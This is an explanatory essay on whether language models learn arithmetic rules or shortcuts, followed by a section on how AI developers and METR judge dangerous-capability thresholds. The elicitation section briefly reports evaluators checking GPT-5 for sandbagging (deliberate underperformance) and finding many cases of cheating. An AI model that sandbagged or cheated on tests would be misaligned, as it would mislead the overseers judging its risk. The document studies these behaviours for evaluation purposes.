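In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and argued that large ones have "emergent abilities" that smaller ones lack. Three-digit addition became a standard example. Krakauer and colleagues report scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The ability to add seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model.

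### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from exact-match scoring. The reasoning is the same as for the twenty-digit sums. If each of the *L* tokens in an answer has the same independent chance *p* of being right, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its accuracy on a five-token answer is 3% when *p* is 50%, 33% when *p* is 80% and 77% when *p* is 95%. Most of the rise comes late, even if *p* grows steadily.

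To apply this to the three addition scores, suppose every answer has three digits and each digit is one token. The models would have to get 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right to score 1%, 8% and 80%. The second model is about one doubling larger than the first, and the third is nearly four doublings larger than the second. Exact-match accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling between the first two models and by 19 between the last two. The share of correct digits rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so it shows no late jump.

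Schaeffer and colleagues accept that tokens aren't independent, but treating them as independent matched their results for four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, exact-match accuracy for the longer answers seemed to jump as model size increased. The same answers improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead. Larger tests also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. A model that gets one sum in 200 right has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, so a short test can miss the early part of a rise.

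They then turned to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two strict measures accounted for more than 92% of the jumps reported there. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model ranked the right option first and none otherwise. This may be partly because the tests used those measures often. More direct evidence came from LaMDA, a family of Google models, whose jumps disappeared when the score depended on the probability a model gave each option.

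Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, he argued, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also pointed to tasks on which the jump remains under more forgiving scoring, such as a test of phonetic spelling where loss still fell sharply at a certain model size. On some other tasks, models got worse as they got larger until one suddenly did well, which is hard to attribute to the scoring. He had also seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match scores.

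That last objection is now weaker. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes later work in which measures based on the probability of the right answer, taken from very small training runs, helped predict results on several well-known tests. Wei's point that some jumps are real has held up better. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a model produced. Strict scoring explains the jump in addition accuracy well, but it does not explain every jump.

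Krakauer and colleagues argue that high accuracy is no better than a jump in accuracy as evidence that a network has reorganised internally. A pocket calculator is very accurate, but only because engineers built the right functions into it.

A smooth partial-credit curve also does not show that a model lacks a rule. Imagine two models that each get 40% of the digits right in three-digit answers. One uses column addition, but so unreliably that it gets each digit right only 40% of the time. The other has memorised the last digit of the sum for every pair of last digits, so it always gets that digit right, and it guesses the other two with a one-in-ten chance each. If the first model becomes more reliable and the second learns shortcuts for the other digits, both partial-credit curves rise smoothly. Their exact-match scores differ at the start (6.4% and 1%), but neither score shows which model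 uses the rule.

### Where the mistakes fall

The kinds of mistakes a model makes can also help show whether it has learned a rule. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. Told to answer with only the number, GPT-5.2 got every product right up to 126 × 126 but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82, so its horizon was 126. When it had to say whether a string of ones and zeros contained an even or odd number of ones, its horizon was only four characters, because it got 11000 wrong.

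The horizon stops at the first mistake, so the measure is very sensitive to occasional slips. A model that gets 99% of products right, with its mistakes falling at random, has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 products up to 10 × 10 right. To reach a long horizon, a model must make its mistakes mainly on large or difficult problems. Sato argues that a model that works answers out does this, whereas gaps in a memorised table could fall anywhere.

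Sato tested the argument on seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, using every product up to 99 × 99. A wrong answer counted as structured if it differed from the right one by 10, 20 or another multiple of ten up to 100:

| Parameters | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy | Structured mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 78% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% | 76% |
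| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 84% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% | 87% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 90% |

The smallest model gave 2 for 1 × 1, and the next one gave 42 for 1 × 21. The 32-billion model gave 1,006 for 34 × 29, where the correct answer is 986. A person doing long multiplication could easily make this mistake by mishandling a carry. Carries also hurt larger models more, relative to how well they did otherwise. The correlation between a model's success on a product and how often that product appears in a large collection of web text fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato concludes that the models shift from memorising to calculating as they grow.

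This evidence is suggestive, but each part has another possible explanation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model could get it right from a small memorised table and estimate the rest. Its mistakes would then be structured even though it had no general method. Even the smallest model, which Sato regards as relying on memory, made structured mistakes 58% of the time. The fall in the correlation is also partly a result of high accuracy. When a model gets nearly everything right, its successes and failures can't correlate strongly with anything. Ignoring ties in the frequencies, the highest possible correlation is about 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. As a share of that maximum, the correlation still falls, from 31% to 18%, but by much less than the raw correlation does.

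The horizons depend on the wording of the question. In the table, the 72-billion-parameter model has a longer horizon than the 32-billion-parameter one, but with a different prompt the figures were 40 and 46, respectively. The general rise from the smallest models to the largest is more reliable than any one comparison between models.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and identified the neurons, or individual units of the network, that most affected the answer. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as whether the first number was even. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the model's scores for numbers in that range.

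Several neurons of this kind can together pick out an answer that none could alone. Suppose one neuron boosts answers between 150 and 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a bag of heuristics.

They could sort 91% of the most important neurons in the smaller Llama model into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, but a shortage of relevant neurons did not cause the failures.

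Pythia's public checkpoints made it possible to follow the heuristics over training. The final set developed gradually between step 23,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. At every checkpoint in that period, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero, so there was no sign that the model had another method. This closely matches the first observer's picture, based on the rising scores for twenty-digit sums, of a model that keeps adding shortcuts. However, Pythia was already good at these problems by step 23,000, so the analysis doesn't cover the main rise in its accuracy.

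The difference between a bag of heuristics and a rule is also less sharp than the name suggests. The small network that learned to add on a loop of 113 numbers added up scores from several periodic patterns, and we could call its method a rule because the right answer always had the highest total. Llama's heuristics don't meet that standard, because they fail on some problems even within the range Nikankin and colleagues tested.

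That range was narrow because every number was a single token, which in Llama 3 means no larger than 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues note that people's methods depend on separating numbers into digits, and a model that processes digits one at a time might work differently. Later work suggests that shortcuts may be only part of what a model does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models solving word problems first formed an abstract representation of the required operation and then computed the answer. The first step could be general even if the second relied on shortcuts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

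### Carrying by degrees

A model that writes its answer from left to right has a problem that a child doing column addition avoids. It has to decide whether to carry into a column before it has written anything for the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They describe the decision in terms of a quantity they call the carry potential:

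carry potential = (sum of next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The whole-number part of the carry potential is the correct carry. In 4,999 + 5,000, for example, the columns to the right of the thousands column each add up to 9, so the carry potential for the thousands column is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, and the carry is 0. In 4,999 + 5,001, the ones column adds up to 10 instead, so the carry potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1, and the carry is 1.

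Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds it down. With exact estimates, it would get every sum right. With a small error, it will often confuse 0.999 with 1, and each extra column of nines makes the gap ten times smaller. In Qwen3-4B, the mistakes did cluster near these boundaries, and the digit was typically off by one. A simple classifier could also recover the right digit from the model's internal activity when the model had written the wrong one.

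A network may not use information that researchers can read from it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this with carries in Olmo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of its later training. Classifiers could read the carries at both stages Dalton tested. Dalton then replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. One method produced the expected answer in 1.6% of 64 cases at the early stage and 12.5% at the final stage, and another never did. The model may store carries in a form that these methods can't change, or it may not use them as column addition does.

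Larger models make mistakes that fit the idea of a noisy carry. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those from GPT-5 and 92% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one kind, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. In the other, it carried from a column that came to 9 or failed to carry from one that came to 10. These columns put the carry potential just below or just above 1.

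Bie and colleagues also tested whether these carrying slips are independent, as in the example of the twenty-digit sums. They counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first slip, and the counts were often close to what independent slips would produce. This supports the second observer's view that the model might have the rule and apply it unreliably. Bie and colleagues themselves conclude that the models rely on "error-prone strategies".

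Their results also weaken one test for shortcuts. Yan and colleagues argued that slips can't explain accuracy that falls and then recovers as numbers grow. GPT-5's accuracy recovers, but mainly when the number of digits is a multiple of three. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, with any left over in a shorter group at the end, and it seems to line numbers up less reliably when there is a shorter group. A model that knows how to add columns but sometimes misaligns them could therefore show the same fall and recovery.

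A model may also switch between methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if a model always uses the same procedure. The formula fitted addition by Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps, the formula fitted. One explanation is that Gemini Pro normally uses different methods for different lengths, as children choose between counting on and counting from one. Nobody observed Gemini Pro switching methods, so the evidence is much weaker than Siegler's evidence for children.

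### Kripke's puzzle and longer numbers

Testing a model on longer numbers raises a philosophical problem about what any test of a rule can establish. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) take this problem from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and when someone asks you for 68 + 57, you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both meanings, so the sceptic asks what fact about your past makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one.

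Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of problems can't establish that a model has a rule, even if the problems are new to it. Adding more problems only makes the set larger. This is true of rules in the strict sense, but it applies equally to people. Kripke's reply was that a community's practice of correcting its members settles which answer is right. That practice may determine what "plus" means, but it doesn't show whether a particular network will get the next sum right.

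A test can still rule out particular alternatives to the rule. If a network has trained on sums of up to 15 digits, an obvious alternative is a method that fails at 16 digits. Barman and colleagues found several networks that behaved this way, including Llama-3.2-1B, which they trained further on addition in two ways. In the first, it saw ordinary text. In the second, they also gave it a numerical representation of each number and trained it to track features such as digit positions and carries.

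| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | Up to 15 digits | 16–17 digits | 18–19 digits | Last digit of the sum readable inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| With numerical information | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 84.8% |

Accumulating slips can't explain the first row. If a model gets 94% of sums with up to 15 digits right and is equally likely to slip in every column, it should get well over 80% of 17-digit sums right. In the second row, a classifier could usually read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal activity. The model therefore had some of the right information, but it failed on numbers only three or four digits longer than those in training. However, the last digit is the easiest part of a sum, because it never depends on a carry.

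Failure on longer numbers doesn't prove that a model can't add, either. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on sums of up to 20 digits. It then failed every sum with 23 or 24 digits. When they marked which column each digit belonged to, it got 34% right, though the marks gave no information about carrying. Part of the original failure must therefore have come from losing track of the columns. Barman and colleagues accept that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

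Stating the rule in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure that adds the last two digits, passes on the carry and repeats, and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Its written steps were fully correct for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, so it must often have reached the right answer in some other way, or despite mistakes in the steps. The scores alone might suggest that it followed the procedure with occasional slips, since a constant chance of error per step would give about 48% at 35 digits (0.9^7), not far from the actual 39%.

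### With and without written working

Most of these tests ask for an immediate answer, but people usually let current models write out their working first. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains why this can help. To multiply 4 by 23 directly, a model must have learned to multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers. If it can write down intermediate results, it only needs 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 10 = 80, 4 × 3 = 12 and 80 + 12 = 92. A model that can do each small step and knows how to break the problem up may be able to solve kinds of problems it has never seen.

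Working in steps makes a large difference in multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written working, most models solve more than 90% of problems with three-digit numbers, but even the leading models cannot multiply five-digit numbers. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 updated in June 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered seven multiplication problems correctly five times out of five, including products of two nine-digit numbers. Given the limits on immediate answers, the models probably worked out the longer problems in steps. They could also have seen one of the problems before, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

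In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani finds that the newer GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-step reasoning questions without writing down the steps. The questions were not arithmetic, but the result is a reason not to treat GPT-5.2's mistake on 127 × 82 as a lasting limit.

Measuring how much the working adds is hard because models often reason even when asked only for an answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared 29 models on a set of mathematics problems and measured their scores without working in two ways, by requesting an immediate answer or by forcing one. When the models were ranked by how much they gained from working, switching between the two methods reversed the order of 84 pairs, about a fifth of all pairs.

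Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B at three stages of training. Only the last version, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, gained significantly from written working, by 6.2 percentage points. That gain was not significantly larger than the first version's, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a change. Dalton also gave each version the working that the others had written. All three did about equally well with the same working, and all three did better with working from the final version. This suggests that the earlier versions could already use good working but were worse at producing it, so judging them only by their own answers would underestimate what they could do with help.

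Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to perfect on long sums when it could run code, and Bie and colleagues traced its remaining errors to times when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running code makes the computation exact, but the model still has to translate the question into the right code. A high score with tools is therefore good evidence that the model and its tools together can add, but almost no evidence about whether the network has a rule for addition.

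### Stuck or slow?

Some accuracy curves stay low for a long time, and it can be hard to tell whether the model is learning slowly or is stuck. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model of Meta's OPT type on 100 million words and tracked its grammar over 30,800 training steps. They used BLiMP, a test with 67 categories of grammar and 1,000 pairs of sentences in each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the grammatical one should be more predictable to the model.

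In 34 categories, the model on average favoured the grammatical sentences both early and late in training. In 9, it favoured the ungrammatical ones early and the grammatical ones late, and no category changed in the opposite direction. In the other 24, it favoured the ungrammatical ones in both periods, though in one of these it had come to favour the grammatical ones by the end.

Manna and colleagues think that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, then has difficulty overriding these patterns when they favour the ungrammatical sentence. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "is about" is roughly 649 times as common as "is irritating", so a model that uses only neighbouring words will prefer the second sentence. They judged that this explanation correctly predicts the model's preference in 12 of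 the 14 stuck categories that seemed to be fair tests of it. They made these judgements by inspecting the sentences, already knowing the model's results, and had not yet checked them against a word-pair model.

They also judged that word pairs favor the correct answer in all 30 of the early-success categories they could assess, so the model may have been right from early on without any grammatical rule. Early success is therefore no better evidence of a rule than a sudden jump in accuracy.

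Flaws in the test may explain some of the failures. One pair of sentences, meant to check whether a model knows which verbs need an object, contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to". The ungrammatical sentence uses much more common words, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with grammar. Manna and colleagues set aside five stuck categories because of problems like this and another five because the model barely distinguished the sentences.

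The scoring method can also make a category look worse than it is. It adds up a measure of unpredictability separately for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a few very surprising sentences can outweigh the rest. Suppose the grammatical sentence scores 50 and the ungrammatical one 60 in nine pairs, but they score 1,000 and 500 in the tenth. The model is right about nine pairs out of ten, but the totals are 1,450 and 1,040, so the category counts as wrong.

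The nine late successes show why it is risky to call a model stuck. The main shift in these categories came around step 20,000 on average, so if training had stopped at step 10,000, most of them would probably have looked like the 24 failures. We also cannot assume that the 24 would have stayed wrong with more text, since 100 million words is far less than a large language model is normally trained on.

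As with the people and networks sorting bugs, a consistent preference for the wrong answer suggests that the model has learned a pattern other than the rule. More training may correct this, but only if it includes enough cases where the pattern and the rule lead to different answers.

Changing the training is a more direct test. According to Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025), models with as many as 12 layers got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right under standard training. They had learned a partial solution that did not store the intermediate results needed later. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that a two-layer model, which had also failed completely, reached 99% without writing out its steps after the researchers made one addition to its training. The model had been capable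 of learning to multiply, and its flat curve had come from the way it was trained.

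## How developers and evaluators judge dangerous capabilities

Several AI developers have announced how capable a model would have to be before they apply stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report describes these capability thresholds as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and call for new protections. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer has to interpret test scores, and a low score may reflect how people trained or tested the model.

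### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such experts. It compares the model with what would be possible using only the best AI of 2023, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what last year's model could do.

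OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. For AI that improves AI, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

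Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. The previous version, from September 2025, based the level for chemical, biological and similar weapons on expected harm.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it could | What the wording concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic training | Help to a user |
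| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace scarce experts on a well-funded team | Replacement of experts |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all the company's researchers, or if automation helps to double the pace of AI progress | Ability, or an effect on research |
| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | Help each researcher as much as a capable assistant would | Help to a user |
| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025 version) | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Expected harm |

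None of these thresholds depends on whether the model has learned a rule. A bag of heuristics would be as dangerous as a general procedure if it gave a malicious user the right answers. But testers can try only some of the problems such a user might bring, and a general procedure would be more likely to work on the ones they don't try.

### Who decides, and what happens when the evidence is unclear

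There is no fixed score at which a model counts as having crossed these thresholds. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen beforehand might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, now make the final decision.

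At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI did not describe its tests in detail in that version. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, praises parts of the latest update but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

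Some judgement is unavoidable, because no test score directly measures how much a model would help a weapons programme. But judgements are harder for outsiders to check than scores, and developers can support them poorly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get accurate answers from such surveys.

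All three companies have sometimes taken precautions, or said they would, without deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out had become difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind says it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level.

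OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cybersecurity. This is a much weaker claim than saying Astra had the ability. A company that acts on the weaker claim will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it doesn't have to wait for proof that a model is dangerous.

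Anthropic has also changed what a threshold triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry and says it cannot adopt alone.

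### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. Testers may reword the prompt, let the model write out its working, give it tools, keep the best of many answers, or train it further on similar tasks. In the accuracy formula, a better prompt may raise *u*, the share of trials on which the model uses a procedure it already has. Tools and checking mostly raise *e*, the share of those trials that the model gets right.

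Without elicitation, a test can miss an important ability. As with twenty-digit sums, a modest gain in reliability per step makes a large difference over many steps. If tools and a chance to check its work raise a model's success rate from 80% to 95% per step, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 11% to 60%. A tester who saw only the 11% might conclude that the model couldn't do the task, while a determined user could soon discover that it can.

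Developers have made this kind of omission themselves. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic said some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models' capabilities by much. It also dropped a requirement to use a fixed amount of computing on elicitation and said testers should match the effort they would expect from potential attackers. That standard is sensible for a misuse threshold, but testers have to guess how hard an attacker would try.

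Further training makes the result harder to interpret. If a model's accuracy rises from 0% to 90% after testers train it on a thousand examples, the training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The difference is crucial to anyone asking whether the original model had learned a rule. But if an attacker who stole the model could do the same training, it matters much less to a developer deciding how to protect the model.

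A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to check the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of this. METR judged that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more able than it is. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident in the test results. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, so a review like this can provide evidence against sandbagging but can't rule it out.

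### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes successfully in half of its attempts. The model itself may need only five minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

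To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2 whatever the value of β. For 80% success, the curve gives

80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/β)

Two models can therefore share a horizon of one hour and differ a great deal in reliability:

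| Time a person needs | Success if β = 0.86 | Success if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 93% | 99.8% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |

The first model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, and the second's is 30. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which is close to the first model's ratio. At 99% reliability, the same formula gives horizons of about 17 seconds for the first model and 6 minutes for the second. The 99% figures are much less trustworthy because a few faulty tasks can greatly change an estimate so near the top of the curve.

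The 50% level is a convention, like Brown's 90% criterion for children's grammar, and crossing it doesn't necessarily mark a change in the model. METR wants to know the success rate over a collection of tasks, and that rate can't distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the one-hour tasks from one that solves each of them half the time, which is the difference between Anna and Ben. A shallow curve isn't evidence that the model lacks a rule, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for a model.

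The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reports success rates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, an article about METR's 2026 update, the older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. The article puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. METR had also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so the two estimates don't come from quite the same test.

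Models eventually become too capable for a fixed set of tasks to measure their limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on earlier trends and information that Anthropic supplied.

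METR's later assessments have depended even more on such information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own, for which it had ten working days. In November, METR (2026) published a summary for Mythos 5.2 that called the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic had the right to edit this summary before METR approved the final text.

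### A threshold met by expectation

Another Anthropic threshold concerns whether AI can speed up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend looked likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

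Doubling the rate of progress is hard to achieve. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling what each researcher gets done might not be enough, since twice the effort may not produce twice the progress.

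Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was whether the threshold would be met if AI doubled the pace of research while something else, such as a shortage of new ideas, halved it, leaving overall progress at its old rate. Under the July wording this would not count, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress.

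METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the evidence at Anthropic. The public report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

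The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then have caused most of the change, as the definition requires, but much of the doubling depends on a figure that METR calls very uncertain.

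People who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for accelerating AI R&D. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying after reading its later assessment that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed.

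On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading, while the earlier statement concerns a single model.

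A good reason to let expectations count is that the research behind new models is already finished by the time benchmark scores show faster progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. If the rate is 1.9 and rising, a company that waits for a firm measurement above 2 will probably act late.

Expectations are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic relied on its forecast to declare the threshold met, but a company could also cite a private forecast as a reason to wait, and readers would find it just as hard to check.

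For this threshold, Anthropic had to estimate a real-world effect, the pace of its own research. The estimate drew on benchmark scores, which are success rates, but nobody had to decide whether any model had learned a rule, because evaluators can measure how quickly successive models improve without being sure how they solve their tasks.

### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic judges each model's biological capabilities separately. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026), which reports tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, placed the model above the lower threshold but below the higher one. Anthropic made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the general-release version of the previous model. In November it judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either.

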